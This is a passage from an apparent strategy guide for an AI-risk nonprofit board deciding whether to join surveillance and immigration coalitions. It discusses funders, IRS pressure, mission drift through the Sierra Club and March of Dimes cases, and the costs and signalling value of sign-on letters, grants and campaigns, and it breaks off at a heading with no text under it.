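Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its AI program focuses on the dangers of advanced systems. It has also funded work that divides the parties. Until 2021 it ran a program to reduce imprisonment in the United States, which it then spun off with $50 million.

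The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants funded largely by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The fund is mainly concerned with humanity's long-term survival, but its 2025 round had separate tracks for freedom and fairness. An applicant to the freedom track could make the argument about bulk searches and seizures of power and stay within the fund's purpose.

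Omidyar Network, founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar, is closer to the civil liberties groups because it supports work on digital rights and the power of technology companies as well as AI policy. It gives through both a charity and a company, and a company can fund lobbying that a foundation can't.

FLI's endowment comes mainly from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave in 2021. In 2024 the institute offered up to $4 million for projects to counter the concentration of power through AI. FLI itself signed the March 2026 letter on Section 702, so it would have trouble objecting if a grantee did the same.

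None of these four funders is known to forbid grantees from working on surveillance or immigration, but most of their grant agreements are private. A grant for "technical research on model evaluations" also excludes an anti-surveillance campaign, even if surveillance isn't mentioned in the agreement. The documented limits are the election ban, the tax on earmarked lobbying, and any purpose and lobbying clauses the group has signed.

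Beliefs about what donors would dislike are guesses. Donors might want to stay out of fights over immigration because they need Republican support for frontier AI rules. They might also welcome criticism of the Pentagon, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Critics may bring up these investments, which are public knowledge, but neither donor is known to have asked a grantee to take a side.

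Such guesses influence boards because so few donors fund this field. Coefficient Giving has long been its largest philanthropic funder, and one donor supplied nearly all of FLI's revenue in 2025. Suppose a single funder provides half of the example group's $4 million. If the board believes that an immigration letter creates a 2 percent chance of losing that grant for a year, the expected loss is $40,000, almost as much as the $50,000 estimated earlier for lost Republican cooperation. If the true chance is zero, a board that gives up the letter for this reason protects no funding.

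The director should ask the program officer whether the funder objects to the position. A half-hour call costs $50 and may make the guess unnecessary. The director should not promise to spend the grant on lobbying for the position, because even an oral agreement to do so would earmark the money.

### Federal pressure on nonprofits since 2025

In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed the memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). It lists "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among the common threads behind political violence. It directs terrorism task forces to investigate the funders, officers and employees of organizations that sponsor or aid the perpetrators. It also directs the IRS to make sure that no tax-exempt organization finances political violence, "directly or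 indirectly", and to refer offenders to the Justice Department.

As written, the memorandum does not restrict a letter about facial recognition. It requires officials to act within existing law, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Presidential Memorandum on Countering Domestic Terrorism* (2025) notes that the memorandum neither targets specific tax-exempt organizations nor revokes any exemption. But the memorandum does not define "extremism on migration", and "indirectly" could cover a lot. It also treats organized doxing (publishing people's private information so that others will harass them) as a form of domestic terrorism, and mentions ICE agents as victims. A group that opposes face scans by ICE should refuse to sign or fund anything that publishes agents' names or home addresses.

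Pressure on nonprofits increased in 2026. In January, Republicans on the House tax-writing committee urged the IRS to supervise nonprofits more closely and revoke tax exemptions. In August, the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and others, and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections.

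Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock objected on September 2. Their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), cites a law that makes it a crime for senior executive officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. They also recalled the 2013 controversy over how the IRS treated conservative groups' applications, when Republicans were the ones demanding neutrality.

Walker (2026) reports in *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations of left-wing groups by November. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, and none of the organizations named in the August report is a frontier-risk group.

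The IRS has also proposed that nonprofits disclose their leaders' convictions for fraud or terrorism (CBS News, *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*). Tracinski (2026), in *Trump Is Reshaping IRS Rules to Defund Minority Programs and Empower Churches*, criticizes a proposed rule that would end tax exemptions for private schools that offer support aimed at minority students. That rule would not apply to a frontier-risk group, but it is evidence that the administration will use tax status to pursue aims unrelated to violence.

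Revoking a tax exemption is normally slow. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) describes an examination, then an independent appeal, then federal court. A faster route may be coming under a draft executive order described in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties*, which relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The order, under section 501(p) of the tax code, would let the president suspend an exemption immediately. A suspended charity that depends on deductible gifts could run out of money before it proved it had done nothing wrong.

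The example group can roughly estimate the cost of this risk. If signing an immigration letter adds a one-in-500 chance of an IRS examination that would cost $200,000 in lawyers' fees and staff time, the expected cost is $400. An added one-in-5,000 chance of a suspension that costs the group half its yearly income raises the total to $800. Both probabilities are guesses, but even if they were ten times as high, the expected cost would be $8,000, well below the estimate for lost Republican cooperation. The board should redo the calculation if the president signs the draft order, and especially if he uses it against an organization that only published letters and reports.

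Funders may worry more than the figures justify, because the memorandum names them as targets. A foundation that supports fifty groups could be investigated over any one of them. This is another reason to call the program officer before signing an immigration letter, but it doesn't apply to a Section 702 letter with Republican supporters.

Good records are a charity's least expensive protection against an IRS investigation. The timesheets and budgets it keeps to stay within its lobbying limit would also help it answer an examiner. Marquez (2026), in *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*, explains the agency's investigative tools and how organizations can prepare for them. Some lobbying on IRS examinations would not count toward the limit, since the regulation exempts communications about legislation that could affect a charity's own existence or tax status. The exemption would probably cover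 lobbying on the PROOF Act, which two House Democrats introduced in September to guarantee nonprofits due process in IRS examinations.

### British charities

Britain has no equivalent of the $350,000 limit. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets them campaign to change the law or government policy as long as the campaign supports their charitable purposes. Such campaigning may take up most of a charity's resources for a time, but it must not become the charity's only continuing activity. As in the United States, a charity may not support a political party or candidate.

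Courts in England do not accept changing the law as a charitable purpose in itself. In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1981), a judge refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International because its aims included getting governments to change their laws and decisions. An organization that exists to get superintelligence banned would face the same obstacle and may have to operate as an ordinary nonprofit company, without tax relief on donations.

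Trustees must therefore consider the subject of a letter more carefully under the British rules than under the American ones. If a frontier-risk charity's governing document lists only research and education on AI safety as its purpose, its trustees need to explain how opposing live facial recognition by the police serves that purpose, and should record their reasons in the minutes. A charity whose purposes include human rights will find this easy. Before a general election, a charity must also register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 on campaigning that could reasonably be seen as influencing votes, even if it never mentions a party.

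## How a wider agenda changes an organization

Anti-surveillance work can change an organization over several years in ways its board comes to regret, even if the work is legal and funders approve of it. Suppose the example group's board votes in January 2027 to spend $200,000, the cost of one analyst for a year, on closing the data broker loophole. This is issue expansion, and the board chose it knowing the cost and free to refuse.

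By the end of 2029, the analyst has won a grant that pays for a second analyst. A communications officer spends a quarter of the week on requests from coalition partners, and the director spends a day a week in the partners' meetings. The work now takes up 2.45 positions, or $490,000 a year. The board chose to spend $200,000 of that. The other $290,000 is mission drift, which came from small decisions by people who didn't think they were changing the organization's purpose.

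### How expansion turns into drift

The first person hired for the wider agenda changes which proposals reach the director. A privacy lawyer reads every surveillance bill, knows people at EPIC and notices opportunities the rest of the staff would miss. The lawyer's memos will probably be good, and no colleague has the job of arguing against them.

New employees also have ideas about which issues belong together. The political scientist Jesse Crosson told Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, that strategists may first bundle causes to help a party. A generation later, people who grew up with the bundle assume that the causes naturally go together, and they ask their employers to act accordingly. Crosson admits that this account is controversial.

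A restricted grant gives the new issue its own income. When a $200,000 grant for surveillance work runs out, the director must either lay off an analyst or look for more money for the same purpose. Most will look for the money, and in the rush to renew the grant they may never ask whether the analyst could do more good elsewhere.

Partners expect support in return, and breaking a promise to them can do more damage than refusing at the start. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, promised to help Black residents of Shiloh, Alabama, whose homes flooded after the state enlarged a highway. Robert Bullard, a leading scholar of environmental justice, decided that the club and its director had not kept their word. He cut his ties with the club and told Inside Climate News that six months of working with the director had "busted three decades of trust and goodwill" (*Layoffs, Votes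 of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave*). A frontier-risk group that joins a surveillance coalition for only one vote should tell its partners so when it joins.

Each position also makes the next refusal harder to explain. Suppose the group joins its allies in signing a letter that asks Congress to close the data broker loophole. ICE is one of the agencies that buy data, so the allies next write to Congress asking it to stop ICE's purchases. Then they ask it to stop ICE from matching the purchased data with face scans, and later they write a letter opposing the face scans themselves. Each request closely resembles the one before it, so whoever wants to refuse has to defend a small distinction to disappointed allies. The group would see how far it has moved if it compared each letter with its mission instead of with the previous letter.

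Political parties add to the pressure. Crosson and his co-authors found that groups take more positions outside their own field when their main issue becomes closely tied to one party. On such issues, donating to campaigns did not free groups to stay within their field. Crosson has also heard of party leaders threatening to neglect a group's main issue if it kept working with the other side, though he says this is hard to test on a large scale. If frontier AI rules become a Democratic cause, Democratic allies may expect AI groups to help on immigration too. For now, both parties are internally divided on AI policy, so a group can still refuse fairly easily.

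### Issue niches and identity

Many interest groups avoid this pressure by specializing. William Browne's 1990 study of farm lobbying introduced the idea of an issue niche, a small area of policy that one group makes its own. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) reports that 92 percent of the 402 issues Browne studied affected only a particular commodity, product or stage of production. Most of the groups concentrated on these narrow issues and tried to avoid conflict.

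A niche also gives a group an identity. Michael Heaney's research, which began with a 2004 paper, goes further than Browne's on this point. *The two worlds of lobbying* (LaPira, Thomas and Baumgartner 2014) summarizes his view that creating a unique identity is one of an interest group's main strategic tasks, because it makes the group look more expert and reduces competition. A legislative aide who wants to know whether a testing requirement is workable will call the group known for model testing, but may not think of that group if it is known for fifteen things.

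Baumgartner and Leech measured how unevenly groups spread their lobbying across issues, using a random sample of 137 issues from some 19,000 lobbying reports filed for the second half of 1996. The median issue involved 15 groups, but eight issues involved more than 300 each. The top 5 percent of issues accounted for more than 45 percent of the lobbying, and the bottom half for less than 3 percent. A group that leaves a quiet issue for a popular one may go from being one of 15 groups to one of 300.

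Work on popular issues also requires different staff. LaPira and colleagues examined 248,543 lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 and found that the most crowded fields had more former government officials and more generalists, while specialists were more common in the less crowded ones. Section 702 is a crowded issue, as the 133 signers of the March letter show. A frontier-risk group's technical analysts would be better suited to a narrow question, such as what a company must report after a model fails a safety test.

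None of this proves that specialists win more often. Browne's figures describe how farm groups behaved, and those groups may have chosen narrow issues because their members paid them to. In a later study of a Medicare law, which Washington Monthly summarizes, Heaney himself and Lorenz argued that influence comes from working in many coalitions. They added that a group cannot always choose its coalitions freely, because its options depend on how other groups ally with one another.

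Crosson's work suggests how to reconcile the two views. Lorenz found that varied support helps a bill in committee. But when groups routinely take positions outside their fields, a list of supporters may look varied and still consist of one party's usual allies, so legislators learn little from it. Coalitions that include both parties' allies remain at least as effective as before, though they are harder to build. A frontier-risk group is therefore most valuable to a coalition when legislators know it for one subject and do not expect it to join.

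### The Sierra Club

In November 2025 the New York Times presented the Sierra Club as a warning about broad agendas. For roughly its first sixty years, the club focused on protecting and enjoying public lands. In 2017 its director, Michael Brune, argued that it could not defend the environment from inside "a big, green box". According to Deseret News (2025), the club then took up voting rights, reproductive health care and criminal justice, and in 2020 it called for slavery reparations and for defunding the police.

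Late that year the club surveyed its dues-paying members, who ranked climate change first among its priorities and racism tied for last. More than half worried that the wider agenda would detract from protecting the environment. The survey shows that many members disliked the change, but not how many left because of it.

The staff cuts are easier to document. The Sierra Club had 913 employees in 2022 and expected to have 718 after the layoffs of May 2024 (Bravender 2024, *More layoffs at Sierra Club*), a fall of 21 percent. It announced about 40 more layoffs in the spring of 2025 (Bravender 2025, *Sierra Club to lay off dozens of employees*).

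The loss of members is harder to measure. Deseret News reported that the club had been losing members since a peak in 2019. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, Blackford (2025) counted 3.38 million members and supporters, including people on active email lists. She wrote that the club had changed its counting method, which makes comparisons with earlier years difficult. Some of the apparent loss could therefore come from the new method, but the public figures don't show how much.

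Blackford also disputed the Times' most striking figure, that in 2019 the club paid 108 full-time employees to work on diversity and equity but only two to oppose drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge. She wrote that the club never had 108 people working only on equity, and had instead encouraged all its staff to consider equity in their environmental work. If everyone on staff gives a new issue a few hours a week, a board will struggle to establish the cost, because no line in the budget shows it.

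The club's finances explain the layoffs better than its wider agenda does. The club told its employees that revenue had stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2024 while spending on salaries and benefits had nearly doubled. Blackford points out that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, though prices also rose by more than a quarter in that time. According to The New Republic, the club faced a projected $40 million shortfall in 2023, after spending $151 million the year before. A spokesperson told Bravender that funding and staffing had grown quickly while the club was fighting the first Trump administration. When that funding stopped growing, the club would have had to cut jobs even if every new employee had worked on coal plants.

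Leadership was another problem. Brune resigned in 2021 after consultants found that the club had tolerated "anger and aggression" from managers. Ben Jealous, the second leader after Brune, clashed with the staff union, and more than 90 percent of the 330 union members who voted in 2024 declared no confidence in him and his executive team. Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, attributes more than half of the club's internal troubles to the aftermath of the pandemic. The club depends on trust among its volunteers, which online meetings weakened. Karpf sits on the club's board and has reasons to defend it, but he is also a scholar of social movements who had seen the organization from the inside twenty years earlier. He accuses the Times of confusing changes to the workplace with changes to the club's campaigns.

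The wider agenda probably lost the Sierra Club some members and took up a great deal of management time, but the organization survived. The club reported nearly 200 lawsuits, court briefs and administrative proceedings for 2026 in a year-end email, according to Newsroom America's *Sierra Club Touts 2026 Advocacy Wins, Legal Fights Against Trump Administration* (2026).

### The March of Dimes and Encode

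President Franklin Roosevelt founded the organization now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. The disease struck about 58,000 Americans in 1952. The foundation paid for the development and testing of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955, and in 1957 there were fewer than 6,000 cases. The March of Dimes then had volunteers across the country and a proven way of raising money, but polio was disappearing. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, and in 2003 it began a campaign against premature birth.

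This change of aim was deliberate, and it took little from the old work because that work was nearly finished. The new aim also suited people who had joined to protect children's health. By contrast, a frontier-risk group that takes up surveillance still faces the danger it was founded to prevent, so every hour it spends on surveillance is taken from its original work.

Encode moved in the opposite direction, from present harms toward catastrophic ones. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, at age 15, to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that score a defendant's risk. About 56 percent of voters rejected the measure. The group, then called Encode Justice, later opposed facial recognition. In 2024 it cosponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, which the governor vetoed. The group's next attempt,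 SB 53, became law a year later.

Encode had also dropped "Justice" from its name by then, which suggests that its leaders chose the new direction deliberately. The change was probably easier for a young network of students than it would have been for the Sierra Club, with its state chapters, staff unions and elected board.

### What the cases can and cannot show

People tell these stories because of how they ended, so they can't show how often a wider agenda harms an organization. Suppose that 40 of 100 nonprofits take on a new issue, and that a quarter of those 40 and a quarter of the rest fail within ten years. A reporter could write persuasive articles about the ten that took on a new issue, lost their focus and collapsed, though in this example the wider agenda made no difference. An equally careful reporter could interview the 30 that took on a new issue and survived, and conclude that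 change is healthy.

A sound comparison has to include the organizations that nobody writes about. Debra Minkoff's *Bending with the Wind* (1999) took this approach, tracking when national women's and racial minority organizations changed strategy between 1955 and 1985 and whether they survived. Some changes, for example, were from providing services to political advocacy. The study is therefore more relevant to a research group that wants to start lobbying than to a lobbying group that wants to add a subject.

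The three cases still show what is possible. An organization can replace its aim and survive for decades, as the March of Dimes did. Members can object to a new agenda while the leaders pursue it anyway, as the Sierra Club's survey shows. The example group has no dues-paying members to survey, so it might not learn that its supporters were unhappy until a donor failed to renew.

### The risk of staying narrow

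An organization can also fail by not adapting when the problem changes. Karpf gives an example from the Sierra Club's history. In the 1960s some of its leaders wanted to campaign against pesticides, and the board member Alexander Hildebrand objected that this would dilute the club's work. He dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national issue, as "some woman who is not a scientist". Karpf thinks Hildebrand was clearly wrong, and few environmentalists today would disagree. A club that worked only on wilderness would have had much less to contribute when Congress wrote the clean air and water laws of the 1970s.

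Karpf also doubts that environmental groups would have kept Republican support by sticking to a narrow agenda. He says they became more openly progressive after about 2005 because Republican leaders had turned against their cause. If he is right, AI policy could also become partisan, whichever campaigns frontier-risk groups sign on to.

Frontier-risk groups could face a problem similar to the pesticide one, since many of them focus on what AI companies do before they release a model. If the most likely route to a disaster is a government that uses AI to hold on to power, company testing will miss much of the danger, and working for limits on government data will be part of the groups' original mission.

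But the pesticide case is famous partly because it succeeded. Other boards must have taken up new causes that came to nothing, and nobody remembers the members who objected. Pesticides were also killing birds and fish on land the club already protected, so the link to its existing work was direct and easy to check. A board considering a new cause can ask for a similarly direct link.

### Safeguards for the board

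Many boards would ask whether a new issue is connected to the mission, but this test is too weak because almost everything is connected. Brune argued that border walls shut out wildlife. Blackford wrote in 2025 that parents were keeping children away from public parks where ICE agents might be present. Both connections are real, and neither shows that an environmental group should work on immigration. The example group's board could ask for written answers to harder questions before it votes:

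1. By what steps would success make a large-scale disaster from advanced AI less likely?
2. Why would the money do more good here than in our present work?
3. What will we stop doing to make room?
4. Would we take the same position if the other party held the presidency?

A budget cap limits the damage if the answers turn out to be wrong. The example group might set it at 5 percent of yearly spending, or $200,000. The cap has to cover everyone's time. In the example that opened this section, the two analysts cost $400,000 by 2029, and counting only them would have missed another $90,000 for the director and the communications officer. Restricted grants must also count toward the cap, or a funder could double the program without the board discussing it.

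The work also needs an end date, preferably one tied to the reason for starting. For example, a board that wants to influence the renewal of Section 702 could choose June 30, 2027, a few months after the current certification expires. The work stops on that date unless the board votes to continue and answers the four questions again. No grant should run past the end date. The analyst's contract should either end then or allow a move to AI testing, because otherwise a vote to stop the work would also end a colleague's job.

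Finally, one named person should have the power to refuse requests. In the example group this could be the policy director, as long as someone else manages the surveillance work and raises money for it. Only the board can reverse a refusal, and it must record its reasons. One person can also answer quickly, for example by Friday when a letter arrives on Wednesday. The arrangement helps the analyst too, who can truthfully tell a coalition partner that someone else makes the decision.

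| Safeguard | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Written test | Every proposal passes, or staff copy the answers from the last one |
| Budget cap | The board raises the cap to match what the group already spends, or staff record coalition meetings as "communications" |
| End date | The board extends it twice without new answers to the questions |
| Person who may refuse | A year goes by without a refusal, or colleagues agree to requests before asking |

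These rules favor the existing agenda, and Hildebrand could have used each of them to keep pesticides off the Sierra Club's list. The board should therefore also ask once a year whether the danger the organization was founded to prevent has changed, and invite an outsider to argue that it has.

The board can check for changes in the organization's purpose that don't appear in the budget by asking the five newest employees to write, separately and in one sentence, what the organization is for. If two of them mention surveillance before they mention disasters from advanced AI, the agenda has already changed, and the board should decide whether it wants the new one.

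## Sign-ons, joint statements, grants and campaigns compared

A board that wants to help limit surveillance can choose among at least six forms of involvement, which the table lists from lightest to heaviest. The hours are rough estimates for the example group, valued at $100 each. Every row assumes the same request, such as closing the data broker loophole.

| Form | Staff time | Control over wording | Signal to allies | Partisan exposure | Ease of withdrawal |
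|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | 1 to 20 hours | Full, but none over how others use it | Weak, except to those who receive it | Very low | Easy |
| Sign-on | About 10 hours | Almost none | Weak on a long list, moderate on a short one | That of the whole letter | Nearly impossible after publication |
| Jointly written statement | 40 to 80 hours | Shared; each author can reject a sentence | Moderate to strong | Depends on the text and the partners | Possible until publication |
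| Technical testimony or court brief | 80 to 300 hours, plus lawyers for a brief | Full for testimony, shared for a brief | Strong if it contains new evidence | Low to moderate | Nearly impossible once filed |
| Grant to a civil liberties group | 20 to 40 hours, plus the money | None over what the recipient publishes | Strong to the recipient, weak to others | Low, unless the recipient becomes a target | Easy when the grant ends, hard before |
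| Campaign of its own | 2,000 hours a year or more | Full | Strongest | Highest | Hard |

A sign-on requires fewer resources than any other way to take a public position, and it gives the group the least say over what it endorses. But control does not rise steadily with the resources spent. An hour of private advice can improve a letter's text more than a signature can, because organizers can still correct a draft before they circulate it for signing, though only the organizers will know who helped.

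A group should treat a signature as permanent. The organizers can delete a name from their website, but congressional offices and reporters will still have the original. A public withdrawal can also attract more attention than the signature did, and it annoys both sides.

An organization can file a court brief without having lawyers on staff. The AI for Democracy Action Lab at Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarianism, filed for the Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic in court, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). The lab provided the lawyers to go with the employees' technical authority. The employees signed in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their employers. Signing personally works less well for the director of a 20-person nonprofit, because most readers will assume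 that the director speaks for the organization.

### What the signers of the January letter endorsed

Signing a joint letter can commit a group to demands beyond its own concern. On January 20, 2026, Fight for the Future and 42 other groups wrote to Congress that the "best thing" it could do was to block any Homeland Security funding bill with money for ICE. The "second best" was to restrict ICE's spending severely, with a complete moratorium on surveillance technology, covering license plate readers, data broker databases, spyware, drones, facial recognition, phone tracking and social media monitoring. A frontier-risk group that signed because it opposed bulk data purchases would have endorsed blocking the funding bill as the first choice, with its own concern covered in the fallback option.

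The first request affects more than ICE, because the same yearly bill also funds disaster relief and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American computer networks. A group worried about AI-assisted hacking would have been asking Congress to hold up that agency's budget to put pressure on ICE.

Blocking the bill would also have left in place the roughly $75 billion that the 2025 budget law had already given ICE to spend over several years. Anyone who signed without checking endorsed an incorrect figure of $170 billion for ICE's funding. That is roughly what the law provided for all immigration and border enforcement, including the border wall.

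The signers also called the deaths of three named people "executions" and accused ICE of a "reign of terror". An organization that studies AI has no special ability to judge how those people died, and a reporter could reasonably ask its director to defend the word "executions". In the last paragraph, the signers dismiss "Milquetoast calls for better identification, bodycams, and training". If Congress later offered a bill that kept ICE funded but required training and a public report on every use of face scans, a signer that welcomed it would have to explain why its position had changed.

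The letter's strong language probably served its organizers, who wanted to stop ICE, by helping them recruit local groups that were already protesting. But organizers with dozens of signers are unlikely to revise the text for one more. A frontier-risk group that agrees only with the limits on purchased data can publish its own page about them, or offer the organizers its evidence without signing.

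### The letter with three authors

The Alliance for Secure AI had a different role in the February 26 letter on the Pentagon, which it wrote with Common Cause and Young Americans for Liberty. The three groups addressed it to five Republican and five Democratic committee leaders and quoted a former AI adviser to President Trump who thought the threat against Anthropic was unwise. They did not mention immigration or any agency's budget. With only three groups writing the letter, each could insist on changes, and a text that satisfied both Common Cause and a libertarian youth organization was likely to stay narrow.

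Authors are also responsible for the mistakes. These three finished within two days of Hegseth's ultimatum and made errors in their haste. They named Stacey Plaskett as the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, but Jim Himes held that post. They also wrote that a Pentagon directive had long required "meaningful human control" over lethal force. The directive actually calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and staff on the armed services committees would know the difference. American diplomats have resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks on autonomous weapons.

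If a statement like this takes 60 hours, it costs the example group $6,000, which is $5,000 more than a sign-on. In return, the group gets a text it can defend sentence by sentence, provided it spends some of those hours checking facts.

### Whether letters influence Congress

The most detailed evidence comes from letters that members of Congress write to each other to recruit supporters for a bill. These letters often name the groups that endorse it. In *Cue-Taking in Congress*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) drew on nearly 100,000 of these letters from 1999 to 2010 and analyzed 6,597 House bills. They also used court briefs that groups had signed together to measure how well connected each group was, scoring a group highly if its co-signers were themselves well connected.

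The predicted number of cosponsors (other members who formally add their names to a bill) was 33 for a bill endorsed only by unconnected groups. One endorsement from the Anti-Defamation League raised the prediction to 38, and one from Planned Parenthood, among the best-connected groups, raised it to 51. Without a well-connected group, a bill needed 19 endorsements for a prediction of 38 cosponsors and 61 endorsements for a prediction of 51.

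A group that had never signed a court brief with anyone got the lowest possible score, so the example group would probably start with that score. It would gain more from a well-connected organization's endorsement of a bill on AI testing than that organization would gain from the example group's endorsement of a surveillance bill. Civil liberties groups have little reason to trade endorsements unless the example group offers something else, such as technical evidence.

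Connections mattered less at later stages. A famous endorser had no clear direct effect on whether the House passed a bill, but the number of endorsers did. The predicted chance of passage was 9 percent with no endorsements, 10 percent with ten and 20 percent with 75. The number of endorsers had no clear effect on whether a committee approved a bill, which fits Lorenz's finding, in LegBranch, that large coalitions do no better than small ones at that stage.

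Taken literally, these figures mean that each of the first ten endorsements adds about 0.1 percentage points to a bill's chances. The earlier estimate for a staff year of work on the data broker loophole was also 0.1 points, so a $1,000 signature would achieve as much as $200,000 of work. That is hard to believe. More likely, groups prefer to endorse bills that already have good prospects, and the true effect of one more name is much smaller.

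Support from across the political spectrum can also put some legislators off. *Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals* (Love 2021), a master's thesis on more than 6,000 bills, found that Democrats were less likely to cosponsor a bill when its supporters were ideologically diverse. Love attributes this to Democrats hearing from many single-issue groups and having more trouble telling which to trust. This matters more from January, when Democrats will control both chambers. A letter signed by both the ACLU and a conservative network may reassure Republicans but make some Democrats suspicious, so its organizers should also brief Democratic offices directly.

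### Whether joint comments influence agencies

*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) reviews early research which found that lobbying in a coalition made no difference to success, or was even associated with less of it. It also summarizes a 2012 study by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee of federal rules, which most agencies can issue only after publishing a draft and considering public comments. That study found that coalitions do have influence when their members agree on what they want and some of them can supply technical information.

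Dwidar measured the influence of joint comments by using plagiarism software to find phrases shared by a comment and the final rule. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar explained that small matches count because five extra words may be the clause that outlaws religious discrimination. Coalitions had more influence when an issue attracted little attention. The method can't show that a comment caused the change, because an agency may have wanted the same words anyway.

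Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, studied groups that represent women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. When these groups spoke for their most disadvantaged members, a coalition's diversity and money predicted influence, but working in a coalition did not by itself.

The number of ordinary people who take part seems to matter even less than the number of organizations. The study *Policy Influence* found little evidence that public pressure campaigns aimed at agencies directly make lobbying more successful. It cites research on 22 environmental rules and 1,049 batches of form letters, which found that the agency was more likely to refer to detailed comments than to the letters. Coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress to intervene, though legislators mostly sided with business.

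A frontier-risk group can therefore expect more from contributing two pages of evidence to a joint comment than from just signing it. If DHS proposed a rule on face matching, for example, the group could supply error rates and exact wording for a testing requirement. But much of the surveillance in dispute never reaches the public comment stage. ICE began using Mobile Fortify without asking for public comments, and no one at DHS has to reply to a letter about an existing app.

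### Grants

A grant lets a frontier-risk group pay for work that others do better. EPIC spends about $148,000 per employee, so the $200,000 that pays for one analyst at the example group would pay for about 1.35 positions at EPIC, where experienced colleagues could train the new staff. If other donors gave $50,000 less because EPIC seemed to need less money, the grant would still add one full position.

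Some of the funders described earlier, including the Future of Life Institute, already pay for work on civil liberties or the concentration of power, so funders can support this work without running campaigns themselves. These grants are not evidence that the recipients became more willing to support frontier AI rules. The Future of Life Institute also signed the March letter on Section 702, so any goodwill it has earned could come from the signature, the money or something else.

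Money alone may not earn trust, because people who distrust a movement for being rich won't necessarily trust it more for giving some of the money away. Coefficient Giving made grants to reduce imprisonment for years, and Brian Chen still criticized the well-funded "existential risk" camp, though he was writing about AI policy and may not have had this funder in mind.

A grant is also hard to keep private, because American charities must name, in their public tax returns, every domestic organization to which they give more than $5,000. A general grant to EPIC would support its work against ICE along with its work on data brokers, and a hostile reporter could describe it as funding for ICE's opponents. Restricting the money to research on data brokers gives the donor a better answer to that charge, although EPIC could then move its own funds to the ICE work. The example group should itself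 announce the grant and explain its purpose.

A grant can get results without the funder taking a public stand, but it earns the funder credit mainly with the organization that receives it. Grants may best suit a group that cares more about closing the loophole than about being known for it.

### Running a campaign

A campaign gives the group full control of the message but is by far the hardest form to leave. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organization, reviewed efforts to ban facial recognition and other uses of AI. San Francisco passed the first ban in an American city in 2019, and Berkeley, Cambridge and Boston followed. Some cities later reversed their bans, and others allowed large exemptions, including for criminal investigations. Even a ban on buying the technology can fail if the police are allowed to accept it as a gift. In Europe, years of well-organized work on the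 AI Act still produced a law with wide loopholes.

Somebody therefore still has to watch the exemptions and defend the law after a vote is won. ARTICLE 19 also found that campaigns for bans benefit from lawsuits and pressure on companies at the same time, which few groups with one analyst could manage. If the example group stops after the vote, its partners have to do the remaining work.

### When a cheap signature earns nothing

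Some people in AI policy object that signing a letter takes too little effort to earn any trust. Whether they are right depends on how much more likely sincere groups are to sign than insincere ones. Suppose a civil liberties lawyer thinks that half of frontier-risk groups sincerely oppose surveillance and half only want allies. If 90 percent of the sincere groups and 80 percent of the others would sign a harmless letter, a signature raises the lawyer's estimate that a group is sincere from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If signing requires enough sacrifice that only 60 percent of the sincere groups and 10 percent of the others would do it, the estimate rises to 86 percent.

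The objection therefore holds for a long letter with a popular demand, especially if the signer never does anything else on the subject. It is weaker when the signer visibly risks something. For example, a group that works closely with Republicans sends a strong signal by signing a letter against ICE.

But losing Republican cooperation is a wasteful way to prove sincerity. The earlier estimate of that loss was $50,000 for an immigration letter, and the loss produces nothing except the proof. The example group could instead spend $8,000 summarizing the re-identification research and let the coalition publish the summary without mentioning who wrote it. The lawyers who received the summary would know who wrote it, and a group that only wanted public credit would be unlikely to make that offer.

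## Three requests worked through with numbers

Suppose the example group receives three requests in December 2026. One coalition asks the group to sign a letter to Congress about the data broker loophole. Another asks it to endorse a ban on immigration agents using facial recognition, and a third asks it to lead a campaign against government use of commercial spyware.

To compare them, the board needs a common unit. At the group's costs, a $200,000 staff year adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a federal testing law, so a thousandth of a point is worth $1,000. Two more assumptions apply to all three requests:

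- A new ally from outside AI safety is worth 0.05 to 0.1 points, or $50,000 to $100,000.
- Losing a quarter of the group's Republican cooperation costs 0.5 points, or $500,000. Each 1 percent chance of that loss therefore costs $5,000.

Every figure here is illustrative. A board member who disagrees with one can replace it and see whether the answer changes.

### Signing a letter on the data broker loophole

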